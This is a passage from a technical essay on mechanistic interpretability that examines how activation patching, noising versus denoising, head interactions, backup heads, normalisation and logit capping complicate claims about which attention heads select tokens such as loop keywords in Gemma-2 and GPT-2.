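*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, an entity-tracking study of Gemma-2 2B, leaves a similar question open. Its prompts describe the contents of seven boxes, add an object to one of them, and ask what a box contains. The researchers isolated 50 heads that handle the original description and replaced the outputs of the other heads with averages. They then measured how often the described object was among the two most probable next tokens. Both the described object and the added one were right answers. The selected heads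 did better than the full model on this test.

The researchers infer that some of the other heads suppress the described object, like the negative name movers, but they did not find any. The omitted heads could equally have been promoting rival words. Gemma-2 2B sometimes answers "key", apparently because "contains the key" is a common phrase, and averaging out the heads that promote such words would also raise the right object's rank. The test used only prompts where the model's first choice was a right answer, but a rival could still rank second.

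Another experiment in the same study, on CodeLlama-13B, shows how much the meaning of "suppression" depends on the baseline. The researchers compared prompts with and without a sentence such as "Remove the apple from Box 0". Adding the sentence raised the logits of most objects in the prompt but hardly changed the removed object's logit on average, so the removed object fell behind the others in the ranking. The researchers call this indirect suppression. The term is reasonable if the other objects are the controls, but a search for components that lower the removed object's raw logit might find nothing.

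### What "interfering" leaves out

Causal head gating, a method from 2025, sorts heads by how they affect the model's prediction of the right token. It multiplies each head's output by an adjustable gate and fits the gates to improve prediction on a set of texts. A head is "facilitating" if prediction worsens when its gate closes, "interfering" if prediction improves, and "irrelevant" if the gate makes little difference.

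The method doesn't need a competing token, so it is easy to apply to ordinary text. But like log-probability, the label doesn't show which logit the head changed. In the earlier three-token example, "continue", "break" and "other" had logits of 2, 4 and 3. Suppose one head was adding 1.25 to "break" and another was subtracting 0.74 from "continue". Closing either gate would raise the log-probability of "continue" by 0.64. Both heads would be labeled interfering, although one promotes the competitor and the other suppresses the target.

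A facilitating head is just as ambiguous. On the iPhone prompts, heads 10.7 and 11.10 should be classified as facilitating without raising the logit of "Apple" if "Apple" is the right answer, and as interfering if "Google" is. The gates are useful for finding heads worth examining, but the next step is to measure each head's effect on individual tokens.

### Telling three cases apart

Suppose a researcher denoises one head on a pair of loop prompts, with "continue" as the target and "break" as the competitor. The head may suppress the target or the competitor. It may also have been promoting the competitor in the corrupted run, in which case the patch removes that promotion. The table gives the head's direct contribution to each logit, measured against control tokens, in the corrupted run and then in the clean run.

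| Case | "continue": corrupted, clean | "break": corrupted, clean | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The head suppresses the target | 0, −1 | 0, 0 | −1 |
| The head suppresses the competitor | 0, 0 | 0, −1 | +1 |
| The head stops promoting the competitor | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | +1 |

Reporting the two logit changes separately is enough to identify suppression of the target, because "continue" falls and "break" does not change. It does not distinguish the other two cases, because in both "break" falls by 1 and "continue" does not change. To tell them apart, the researcher has to look at what the head wrote in each run, as well as the change between runs. A contribution below the controls in the clean run points to suppression of "break", while one above them in the corrupted run points to lost promotion.

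Removing the head from each run separately is a second check, provided the later heads stay fixed. If the head suppresses "break", removing it from the clean run raises the logit of "break". If the head instead promotes "break" in the corrupted run, removing it from that run lowers the logit, and removing it from the clean run leaves the logit unchanged.

Researchers often remove a head by substituting its average output, which can make a head that only promotes a token look like one that suppresses it. Suppose a head adds 1 to the logit of "break" on half of the prompts and nothing on the rest, so its average contribution is 0.5. In a clean run where the head adds nothing, substituting the average raises the logit by 0.5, just as removing a suppressing head would.

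The head's weights can help settle such cases. If the head attends to an earlier "break" in the program, the researcher can run Wang and colleagues' copy test on it, with and without the reversed sign. The researcher can also delete or replace the earlier keyword, which should leave a copy-suppressing head with nothing to suppress. A head that still lowers the logit without any earlier "break" must work in some other way.

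Real heads can combine these cases. Suppose that both keywords appear earlier in both prompts, and a copy-suppressing head subtracts 0.5 from the logit of whichever one the model currently predicts. It lowers "continue" on the clean prompt and "break" on the corrupted prompt. Denoising adds the first effect and removes the second, so the logit difference falls by 1. With a gap of 5, that is a recovery of −20%. This head's output depends on the context as much as a selecting head's does, but it always lowers the logit of the keyword that fits.

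In the keyword study of Gemma-2 2B, the small change in the "continue" experiment came from the "break" logit, not from suppression of "continue". If the "break" logit fell under denoising, the patched heads may have suppressed it or merely stopped promoting it, and the published result does not distinguish the two. The difference matters for selection because a head that promotes "break" where the program calls for it, and adds nothing to either keyword's logit elsewhere, could select "break" even though it never raises "continue".

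## Interactions, backup heads and nonlinear steps

A patch changes one head's output while the rest of the model still processes the original prompt, so the measured effect depends on what the other components are doing. A head can look essential when a researcher removes its contribution from a clean run but useless when the researcher inserts the same contribution into a corrupted run, or vice versa.

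### AND and OR circuits

Heimersheim and Nanda explain this with two components, A and B, that feed into a third, C. Only C writes to the output. A and B each equal 1 when their activation is clean and 0 when it is corrupted. In an AND circuit, C needs both inputs, so the output is A × B. In an OR circuit, either input is enough, so the output is A + B − A × B. The table shows how much each patch changes the output.

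| Circuit | Denoising A restores | Noising A removes | Noising A and B removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| OR | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Denoising A starts from a corrupted run, where B is 0, so it restores the OR circuit's output but not the AND circuit's. Noising A starts from a clean run, where B is 1, so it breaks the AND circuit but not the OR circuit, for which B is sufficient. In a transformer, an AND circuit can arise when a later head depends on an earlier one, and an OR circuit can arise when two heads do the same job in parallel.

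The null result for "continue" in the Gemma-2 keyword study therefore has two opposite readings. If the researchers used denoising, the five heads may be necessary but have no effect while other components still hold corrupted activations. If they used noising, the heads may normally perform the task, with other heads able to take over when they are corrupted.

### Four runs and an interaction term

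Real heads fall somewhere between these extremes. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measure how far using causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that divides a cause's effect among the routes it takes. For one head, they compare the logit difference in four runs:

- clean: the whole model processes the clean prompt
- corrupted: the whole model processes the corrupted prompt
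- denoised: the corrupted prompt, with the head's clean output
- noised: the clean prompt, with the head's corrupted output

These give three quantities:

pure indirect effect = denoised − corrupted

natural indirect effect = clean − noised

interaction = clean − denoised − noised + corrupted

Adding the first and third lines gives the second. Denoising therefore measures the pure indirect effect, and noising measures the pure indirect effect plus the interaction. (The names vary. Judea Pearl, who introduced the natural indirect effect, defined it as the quantity that denoising measures.)

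Vaidyanathan and colleagues applied this to GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of Mary-and-John sentences, where the corrupted sentence has three random names. For head 9.9, one of the name movers, the result was

+2.575 − 2.281 = +0.294

Putting the head's clean output into the corrupted run multiplies the odds of the right name by about 13, but taking it out of the clean run divides them by only 1.3. The table gives both factors for eight heads.

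| Head | Role | Denoising | Interaction | Noising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | +2.575 | −2.281 | +0.294 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | +1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | +0.821 | −0.443 | +0.378 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | +1.236 | +1.214 |
| 7.9 | S-inhibition | +0.197 | +0.794 | +0.991 |
| 5.5 | Induction | +0.020 | +1.062 | +1.082 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | +0.365 | −1.249 |
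| 11.10 | Negative name mover | −0.849 | +0.021 | −0.828 |

The name movers have negative interactions, so each contributes less when the rest of the model is processing the clean prompt. Head 9.6 is the second most helpful of the model's 144 heads by denoising but the third most harmful by noising. By contrast, the S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers, do almost nothing in the corrupted run but matter a good deal in the clean one, as does head 5.5, which helps detect the repeated name. The negative name movers hurt in both runs, though head 10.7 hurts somewhat less in the clean one.

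Denoising is better here at identifying the heads that write the answer. Its top three heads are the three name movers, while noising ranks an S-inhibition head, 8.6, first. The choice of corrupted prompt probably explains this. "Mary" doesn't appear in the corrupted sentence, so a head can raise the name's logit only if its own output carries the name. An S-inhibition head can still redirect the name movers, but they can only copy a random name.

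That advantage would disappear with a different corruption. When Zhang and Nanda swapped the names instead of replacing them, denoising the steering heads restored the whole logit difference, because "Mary" was still in the sentence and the name movers could copy it.

Denoising excludes the interaction but still measures the head against one particular background, the corrupted run, so the word "pure" could wrongly suggest that it isolates what the head does by itself. The averages also hide a lot of variation between sentences. For 22 of the 26 heads in the known circuit, the standard deviation of the denoising effect across pairs was larger than the absolute value of its mean.

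### When the two directions agree

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction has a simple form when the model's output varies smoothly:

interaction = (change in the head) · H · (change in everything that bypasses the head)

Both changes are differences between the clean and corrupted runs. The matrix H is the average curvature of the logit difference, as a function of the residual stream, over the region between the four runs. If the logit difference were linear in the residual stream, H would be zero, and noising and denoising would agree however different the prompts were. If the curvature stays fixed, halving both changes halves the linear part of a head's effect but quarters the interaction, so noising and denoising should agree better on similar prompts.

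Their measurements are consistent with this. They ranked the heads of GPT-2 small by noising and by denoising, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Task | Difference between the prompts | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | One word changes between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| Mary and John | The names trade places | 0.919 |
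| Gender bias | A small change of wording | 0.603 |
| Comparing years | The starting year becomes 01 | 0.513 |
| Mary and John | Three random names | 0.509 |

The correlation was even lower in some larger models, at 0.15 for random names in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 for comparing years in GPT-2 XL.

The two directions can both miss part of the mechanism even when they agree. When the corrupted sentence swaps the names, both sentences contain a repeated name, so patching the heads that detect the repetition has little effect. All four induction heads then drop out of the top 26, including head 5.5, which noising ranks second when the corrupted sentence has random names.

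Interactions are also rare in some of the models used to test patching methods. Tracr, a tool that compiles small programs into transformers, gives each variable its own part of the residual stream. In 99 of 129 Tracr models, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found no interaction larger than 0.00001. A method that works well on these models may fail on a model that learned its mechanism through training.

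The keyword study paired prompts at random, so the prompts in a pair may differ in much more than the keyword. The interactions could therefore be large, and patching the same five heads in the other direction might have given a very different recovery.

### Why single scores do not predict a joint patch

Interactions also arise between the patched heads. If a researcher noises heads A and B together, the total effect is

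effect of A + effect of B + cross-interaction

The cross-interaction is the amount by which noising one head changes the drop in output from noising the other. In the AND circuit, noising A, B or both lowers the output by 1, so the cross-interaction is −1. In the OR circuit, noising either head alone has no effect, but noising both lowers the output by 1, so the cross-interaction is +1.

In GPT-2 small, noising S-inhibition head 8.6 lowers the performance metric by 1.214 and noising induction head 5.5 lowers it by 1.082. Their cross-interaction is −0.503, so noising both lowers it by about 1.79 instead of the sum of the two effects, 2.30. This makes sense if 8.6 relies on information from 5.5. The cross-interaction was negative for all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and an earlier head that supports it.

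Two MLPs show the reverse in a task where the model must predict a year later than the one in the prompt. Disabling the MLP in layer 1 lowered the score by 0.374, and disabling the one in layer 2 lowered it by 0.517. Disabling both lowered it by 1.107, which is more than the sum of the separate drops, 0.891. Their functions apparently overlap, so disabling either one alone understates its importance.

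Larger sets add terms for every group of three, four or more heads. Five heads have ten pairs, ten triples, five groups of four and one group of five, which makes 26 interaction terms besides the five single effects. Patching each head separately therefore can't divide the 25.4% recovery for "break" among the five heads. The five highest-scoring heads also aren't necessarily the most important set of five, because two heads that can replace each other may both score zero under noising and be left out.

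Interactions can even reverse the sign of a group's effect. In the Mary-and-John task, noising the 26 heads of the known circuit lowered the logit difference by about 4.8, but noising all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The 118 heads outside the circuit raise the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but lower it by 1.08, towards the wrong name, when the circuit is noised.

### Backup heads and self-repair

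A transformer often compensates for part of what a patch removes. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) disabled attention layers in language models during factual recall and found that another layer compensated. This compensation appeared even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and so might be expected to encourage spare capacity. Disabling a layer affected only a small number of later layers.

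The repair is usually partial. Heimersheim and Nanda cite McGrath and colleagues' figure of about 70%. At that rate, removing a component that adds 2 to a logit would lower the logit by only 0.6. The effect would still be detectable, but it would understate the component's importance.

In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues labelled eight heads as backup name movers, choosing heads whose direct effect on the logit difference was above 2% after the three name movers were disabled. Only four of the eight behave like name movers, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of those four (10.10, 10.1 and 9.0) have about the same effect whether or not the name movers are disabled. These three look more like minor name movers that are always active than like backups.

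The effects of other heads do change when the name movers are disabled. The effect of noising head 10.2 grows from 0.05 to 0.31, and head 11.2, which normally hurts by 0.36, helps by 0.24.

The largest change they report for a single head is in head 10.7, a suppressing head. It normally lowers the logit difference by 1.25 but raises it by 0.27 when the name movers are ablated. This is a change of 1.52, compared with 0.60 for the most responsive of the eight backup heads. It fits the account of 10.7 as a copy-suppressing head, because the model predicts "Mary" less strongly without the name movers, which leaves the head less to suppress. Part of the apparent repair therefore comes from weaker suppression. McGrath and colleagues also found that late MLPs lower the logit of the most probable token, and this effect might weaken in the same way.

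Repair can also occur without any component changing its output. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) traces some of it to the normalisation that rescales the residual stream. Suppose the stream has a size of 10 and its projection onto the difference between two unembedding vectors is 40, so the logit difference is 4. One head supplies half of that projection. Removing it leaves 20, and if the stream's size also falls to 8, the logit difference becomes 2.5 instead of 2. A quarter of the loss seems to have been repaired, although the other components' outputs are unchanged. Rescaling only amplifies what remains, so if the remaining components favoured the wrong token, it would increase that token's lead.

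Rushing and Nanda also describe "anti-erasure", in which later components that normally erase part of a signal erase less of it when its source is removed. Like the change in 10.7, this restores some of the logit without another component replacing the source.

### Finding backups by removing heads together

Gong and colleagues use a formula equivalent to the OR circuit to prove that a perfect backup head cannot be detected in an intact model. While the primary head is working, the backup's output makes no difference, so disabling the backup changes nothing and the gradient of the logits with respect to its output is zero. A head that plays no part in the task gives the same results. To tell the backup from an uninvolved head, a researcher has to remove the primary head first.

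Their method, conditional co-ablation, does this for every candidate head:

1. Disable the candidate in the intact model and measure how much the output changes.
2. Disable the known primary heads and record the new output.
3. Disable the candidate as well and measure the further change.
4. Subtract the first change from the second.

A high score means the head matters more once the primary heads are removed. Gong and colleagues measure both changes with E(v), their probability-weighted variance of logit changes, so the method needs no target token.

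They tested it on GPT-2 small with the three name movers as the primary heads. Setting those heads' outputs to zero lowered the logit difference by only 0.28, from 2.57 to 2.29. Attributing the logit difference to individual heads shows how much changed underneath:

| Heads | Direct contribution, intact | After removing the name movers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | +2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
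| Eight documented backups | +0.57 | +1.68 | +1.11 |
| The other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 | +1.16 |

Gong and colleagues credit the repair to the eight backup heads, but the other heads contributed at least as much. These include the negative name movers, so reduced suppression could explain a good part of the other heads' change.

Disabling the eight backups alone lowers the logit difference by 0.30, and disabling them along with the name movers lowers it by 1.30. The effects of disabling each of the eleven heads individually add up to only 0.67. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers but held the backups at their original outputs, so that they could not respond, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. The backups' response therefore accounts for only part of the recovery.

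The method ranked the documented backups above most other heads, with an AUC of 0.941. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen head from the rest, so guessing gives 0.5. The best attribution score from the intact model had an AUC of 0.665, and measuring only the change after removing the name movers gave 0.758. Subtracting a gradient-based score in the intact model from the same score after removal gave 0.938, so most of the gain comes from comparing the two states.

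Gong and colleagues checked several other explanations:

- Perhaps removing any three important heads would expose the same backups. They searched 5,000 random triples for the 16 that best matched the name movers in the damage they caused, the size of the change in the output and their depth in the model. With these triples, the AUC averaged about 0.40.
- The growth might come from normalisation. Holding its scale at the original values raised the AUC to 0.983, and the backups kept about 80% of their growth.
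- All eight backups lie in the last three layers, so the method might simply favour late heads. Among heads in those layers alone, the AUC was still 0.909.
- The selected heads might not take part in the repair. Preventing the top eight from responding lowered the logit difference by 0.90, compared with 0.27 for random heads.

These controls make it hard to dismiss the result as a general effect of damaging the model. The labels are a weaker point because there are only eight, all from one task in one model, and Wang and colleagues chose them using an arbitrary threshold. Only four of the eight appear in the method's top eight, though heads missing from the original list may still play a part in repair.

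The comparison with 0.665 also makes intact-model methods look worse than they are. Ranking heads by how closely the size of their output varies with that of the name movers scored 0.93 without disabling anything. Like conditional co-ablation, this ranking requires the researcher to have already identified the primary heads, here the name movers.

Evidence from other tasks is weaker. Across twelve tests involving four types of head, conditional co-ablation scores correlated with a separate measure of repair in eleven, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In Gemma-2 2B, Gong and colleagues disabled four induction heads together with ten others while the model continued repeated sequences. The ten chosen by conditional co-ablation did 2.99 times as much damage as a random ten, and the ten chosen by ordinary single-head removal did 2.74 times as much, so the extra step added little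 in this case. The method takes little compute, since scoring every head in Gemma-2 2B took 35 seconds on one GPU.

### From a head's output to a capped logit

Even if no later head or MLP responds to a patch, a head's effect on the logits still depends on the rest of the model, partly because of the final normalisation. Suppose the residual stream has a length of 10 and gives a logit difference of 4. A head then adds a vector of length 5, at right angles to both the stream and the difference between the two unembedding vectors. This raises the stream's length to about 11.2, so the logit difference falls to 3.6 even though the head has a DLA of zero for this pair of tokens.

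Gemma-2 normalises each attention block's output, which has a similar effect inside every layer. According to the *Gemma 2* report, the model uses RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and then applies learned weights. The model adds up the eight heads' outputs before normalising the result.

For example, suppose the first number in each vector is the contribution to "continue" over "break". Seven heads together write (3, 0), and the eighth writes (0, 4). Their sum, (3, 4), has a length of 5, so dividing by the length gives (0.6, 0.8). RMSNorm's divisor differs from the length only by a constant factor, and the example leaves out the learned weights. Without the eighth head, the block would give (1, 0). Removing a head that contributes nothing towards either token therefore raises the block's support for "continue" from 0.6 to 1. Path patching holds the other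 seven heads' outputs fixed, but this doesn't prevent the change, because the normalisation comes after them.

The last step is the cap, which replaces each raw logit z with 30 · tanh(z/30). Suppose that a head adds 1 to the raw logits of two tokens:

| | First token | Second token | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw logits before | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Raw logits after | 21 | 11 | 10 |
| Capped logits before | 17.48 | 9.65 | 7.84 |
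| Capped logits after | 18.13 | 10.53 | 7.60 |

The head raises both tokens' raw logits equally, but the difference between their capped logits shrinks by 0.24. The cap's slope is about 0.66 at a raw logit of 20 and 0.90 at 10, so it preserves more of the increase in the lower logit. *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026), a study of how to train such models, states more generally that shifting all the raw logits equally is not an exact symmetry once a model caps them.

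When both raw logits are positive, equal support therefore favours whichever token is behind. Under denoising, the target usually starts behind, so a head that raises both keywords seems to favour the target slightly. Under noising, the target starts ahead, so removing the same head widens the target's lead and makes the head look slightly harmful.

The distortion is small when the two tokens have similar logits. If "continue" has a raw logit of 12 and "break" has 14, adding 2 to both raises the capped logit difference by about 0.09, or 2% of a gap of 5. This is far too small to explain the 25.4% recovery for "break", but it could matter when a researcher ranks single heads with weak effects.

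In *Whose Effect Is It?*, the size of the error in a linear approximation of Gemma-2's last step came from the combined curvature of the normalisation and the cap. Gemma-2 also caps its attention scores at 50, so adding the same amount to a head's score for every position can change its attention weights.

Calculating the logit difference before the final cap removes the part of the distortion that the cap causes, but the result is no longer the log-odds of one keyword against the other.

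## Testing whether a head selects the keyword

Before testing whether a head selects "continue", a researcher has to define selection. A strict definition requires the head to raise the logit of "continue". A broader one also counts a head that lowers the logit of "break", because softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits.

The broader view works well when only two tokens are likely. Suppose the logits of "continue", "break" and "other" are 2, 4 and −3. Raising "continue" by 3 increases its probability from 0.12 to 0.73, and so does lowering "break" by 3. If the logit of "other" is 3 instead, raising "continue" by 3 increases its probability to 0.67, but lowering "break" by 3 increases it to only 0.24. Suppression can therefore determine the output only if some other part of the model has already made every token except the two keywords unlikely.

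Our working definition of a selecting head is a head whose output favours the target over its alternatives. This definition fits both views, since it is strict if the alternatives include the whole vocabulary and broad if "break" is the only alternative.

The choice affects what *Mechanistic Interpretability of Loop Control-Flow Generation* can conclude about "continue". On the strict view, the claim that the heads do not select this keyword has good support, because the small change came from the "break" logit. On the broader view, a change in the "break" logit no longer counts against selection, so the only remaining support is that the recovery was indistinguishable from zero. Without a confidence interval, a modest effect remains possible.

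The claim that the two keywords rely on different mechanisms also depends on the definition. A model might predict "continue" by default and have a head that raises "break" when the program requires it and otherwise writes nothing. On the strict view, this head selects "break" and nothing selects "continue", while on the broader view the head determines both predictions. A patch meant to help "continue" would move only the "break" logit, as in the keyword study. However, such a head should produce equal direct gap recovery for both keywords on the same prompt pairs. If the study used the same heads and pairs throughout, the contrast between 25.4% and roughly zero counts against this explanation.

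The claim that the heads are "causally involved" doesn't depend on what selecting means. For "continue", it has little support on either view.

### A test sequence for the loop keywords

The tests need two sets of prompt pairs. In a keyword pair, both programs stop inside a loop, and one calls for "continue" while the other calls for "break". In a loop pair, the clean program calls for "continue" and the corrupted one has no loop at all. Every program should sit inside a function, so that "return" is legal throughout. The researcher then denoises the head at the last position:

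1. Record the changes in the logits of "continue" and "break", with "return" and "pass" as control tokens.
2. Repeat the patch along the direct path to the logits.
3. Change the competing token. Use a corrupted program that calls for "pass" inside a loop, and measure "continue" against "pass".
4. Check which positions the head attends to, and project what it writes in each run onto the keywords' unembedding vectors.
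5. Insert the head's saved output into other loop prompts, with different variable names, loop types and wording.
6. Repeat the patch with random heads from the same layers.
7. Patch all eight heads in the layer together, as a rough ceiling on what any of them can transfer.

The table below gives predictions for four hypotheses about a head. These predictions are inferences from how the measurements work, not published results, and they describe pure cases. Changes are relative to the control tokens, except in the row that compares "continue" with "pass".

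| Test | Promotes "continue" | Suppresses "break" | Steers other heads | Supports any loop keyword |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword pair, total effect | "continue" rises | "break" falls | Either or both move | Neither moves |
| Keyword pair, direct path | "continue" rises | "break" falls | Little change | Neither moves |
| Loop pair, direct path | "continue" rises | "break" falls | Little change | Both rise |
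| "continue" minus "pass" | Rises | No change | Depends on later heads | No change |
| What the head writes on the clean prompt | Towards "continue" | Away from "break" | Little along either keyword | Towards both |
| Output moved to loop prompts that call for "break" | "continue" rises | "break" falls | Works only where later heads can use the signal | Little change |

The table omits the random heads and the whole-layer patch because they test whether the effect is large enough to need explaining, not which hypothesis is right.

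A steering head can have the same total effect as a promoter or a suppressor, so the direct-path test is the most useful single test. It doesn't distinguish suppression of "break" from lost promotion, so the sequence of tests also includes a check of what the head writes in each run.

A head that writes whichever keyword fits the program would raise "continue" and lower "break" on the direct path, and would do the reverse when the researcher swaps the clean and corrupted prompts. Such a head is the best candidate for a selecting head on either view.

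Loop pairs are necessary because keyword pairs hide any support the two keywords share. Neuronpedia lists a second Gemma-2 2B feature, labelled as control flow statements in programming, that promotes "break" with a weight of 0.84 and "continue" with 0.79. (Several of the other tokens the feature promotes have nothing to do with programming, so the label may be too neat.)

### Transplanting a selection rule

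*LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model in which the queries of certain heads on one prompt were patched into the same heads on another. The first prompt lists some objects and asks for the fruit. The second lists different objects, including a fruit, and asks for the vehicle. If the queries carry the rule "find the fruit", the patched model should name the fruit in the second list, which is not the correct answer to either prompt.

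Their main score is the share of cases in which this target has the highest logit of any item on the list. They also report the change in the target's own logit. To check whether other known types of head could do the same job, they patched 79 heads of each type:

| Heads patched | Target tops the list | Change in target's logit |
|---|---|---|
| Filter heads | 86.3% | +9.03 |
| Concept induction heads | 8.0% | +5.23 |
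| Function vector heads | 0.2% | −2.13 |
| Token induction heads | 0% | −3.23 |
| Random heads | 0% | −0.96 |

Concept induction heads copy whole concepts, token induction heads copy single tokens, and function vector heads carry information about which task to perform. The comparison favors the filter heads, because the researchers optimized the choice of filter heads to raise the target's logit above those of the other items. They say they don't regard the other head types as competing methods.

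The concept induction heads show a weakness of the strict view. Patching them raised the target's logit by 5.23, but the target rarely had the highest logit. Patching may also have raised other items' logits, or the vehicle's logit may have started too far above the target's. Without the other items' logits, the rise can't be interpreted as selection.

Two further tests help show what the filter heads' queries carry. When the source list contained no fruit, the transplanted queries still picked out the fruit in the new list in 80% of cases, so they can't simply have carried the answer from the old list. When the researchers also swapped the keys of the fruit and an unrelated item, the model chose the unrelated item in 78% of cases. The heads therefore seem to match a request against descriptions of the items.

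The filter heads select an item in the ordinary sense, but other components may produce the answer token. Heads found on the naming task also work on a multiple-choice version, where the answer is a letter such as "d". The rise of 9.03 is a total effect, and patching the filter heads' outputs along the direct path would show how much of it comes directly from those heads.

The transplant almost always fails if the question comes before the list. The model can then mark each item as matching or not while reading it, so it relies less on the filter heads at the final position. Sen Sharma and colleagues removed these marks by replacing the items' internal representations with ones from neutral text. Accuracy fell to 46% when the question came first, but stayed at 96% when it came last.

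For the loop keywords, a comment such as "skip negative values" might likewise involve different heads depending on whether it is above the loop or on the line before the keyword. A failed transplant between these two programs would not show that the head plays no part in either.

### Shuffled donors and random heads

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) used a stricter control in Gemma-2 2B, the model from the keyword study. The prompts contain groups of three arbitrary words that follow one of two rules. Under the ABA rule the third word repeats the first, as in "lamp, river, lamp", and under ABB it repeats the second. The model has to complete the last group.

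Earlier work had divided the heads involved into three stages. Abstraction heads turn words into variables, induction heads infer the rule, and retrieval heads retrieve the word. Wessel saved the heads' outputs from prompts with ten examples and patched them into prompts with one example.

For a matched donor, the last of the donor's ten examples was the target prompt's only example, and both prompts had the same incomplete group. A shuffled donor followed the same rule but shared no words with the target prompt. There were as many random heads as chosen heads, and the random heads came from outside the set Wessel had identified as involved. The table gives accuracy over 200 prompts for each rule.

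| Patch into a one-example prompt | ABA | ABB |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 57.0% |
| Induction heads, matched donor | 70.5% | 84.0% |
| Induction heads, shuffled donor | 54.0% | 78.0% |
| Retrieval heads, matched donor | 67.0% | 81.5% |
| All three stages, matched donor | 87.5% | 93.0% |
| Random heads | 9.0% | 47.0% |

With the shuffled donor, the induction heads kept 69% of their gain on ABA and 78% on ABB. The answer does not appear in the donor prompt, so the heads can't produce this part of the gain by passing the answer along and must carry something about the rule itself.

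Wessel argues that the retrieval heads do not simply insert the answer either, partly because patching them alone reaches only 67% on ABA, while the model reaches 99% with ten examples. This evidence is weaker, because heads that write the answer but supply only part of its logit would also fall short of 99%. A shuffled donor would test the claim directly, but Wessel reports that control only for the induction heads.

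The random heads lowered accuracy by 7.5 points on ABA and 10 points on ABB, each about two standard errors if the samples are independent. In Llama 3.1 8B, random heads raised accuracy by 7 and 6 points. Random heads are therefore not a neutral baseline, and an improvement over the unpatched model may understate or overstate what the chosen heads contribute. For the loop keywords, a researcher should draw many random sets of five heads from the same layers as the chosen five, and report where the chosen five fall in the distribution of results.

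Shuffling is less informative for loop keywords than for Wessel's word patterns. Two Python programs that share no variable names still both need "continue", so a head that writes this word would pass the test as easily as one that encodes that an item should be skipped. A donor program in Ruby could distinguish these two kinds of head, because Ruby uses "next" where Python uses "continue". If patching a head's output from a Ruby program into a Python program makes "continue" more likely, the head encodes the skip and later components supply the word, whereas if the patch makes "next" more likely, the head writes the word itself.

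### When a patch opens a dormant pathway

A patch can change the output as intended by activating a pathway that is normally inactive. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) raised this objection to subspace patching, which replaces only the part of an activation that lies along chosen directions.

Their toy network turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x). The output is 0 times the first value, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third, so it always equals x. The first value varies with the input but has no effect on the output, the second could affect the output but is always 0, and only the third carries x to the output.

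Now suppose the input is 1, and a researcher patches from a run with input 5 along the direction (1, 1, 0). The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for input 5. The patch has this effect without changing the third value, which carries the signal. The first value differs between the two runs, and patching along this direction uses that difference to change the second value, which then affects the output.

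Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John sentences. They trained a direction in the layer-8 MLP to transfer information about which name comes first, although earlier work had found that this MLP contributes little to the task. For comparison, they trained another direction in the residual stream after layer 8. They measured how far each patch reduced the logit difference between the right and wrong names, where 100% means the two logits are equal. They also counted how often the model switched to the wrong name.

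| What they patched | Reduction in logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Makelov and colleagues define the disconnected part of the MLP direction as the part that the MLP's output matrix erases. For the residual stream direction, they use the part that the name movers' query matrices erase. Removing the disconnected part destroyed most of the MLP patch's effect but little of the residual stream patch's effect, so they consider only the MLP result illusory. They also found an even more effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, which suggests that the patch's success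 doesn't depend on anything the MLP has learned.

In both cases, patching one direction had a larger effect than patching the whole activation. A larger effect from one direction is therefore a reason to look further, but it does not prove that the patch used a dormant pathway.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations normally vary in some directions that the next layer ignores, so even a faithful representation can have a disconnected part, and that this also happens in ordinary activation patching. They apply the test to the third value in the toy network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Removing the disconnected part of its direction, (0, 0, 1), leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this remainder gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so this direction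 fails the test too.

This result depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length of about 0.45. Rescaling it to length 1 restores the full output of 5, although Wu and colleagues say it would make the discrepancy larger. The direction through the dormant value also passes after rescaling, because the network has a single output and only one direction affects it. The toy network is therefore too simple to show whether the test can distinguish faithful directions from illusory ones. The general point about disconnected parts still holds.

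They also dispute whether the MLP patch succeeded, because they consider changing 4.2% of answers a failure to find relevant structure. They point out that when there is only one other candidate, lowering a name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the logit difference without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components often contribute to the same task, so three components that each reduce the logit difference by half its original value would together reverse the prediction.

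Patching a whole head avoids the problem in the toy network. The patch inserts a vector that the head writes on another prompt, so it cannot separate parts of that vector that normally cancel. The problem can return when a researcher patches only some of the heads in a layer. Suppose that, on the clean prompt only, one head adds 2 to the logit of "continue" and another in the same layer subtracts 2. The layer contributes nothing overall, but patching the first head alone raises the logit by 2.

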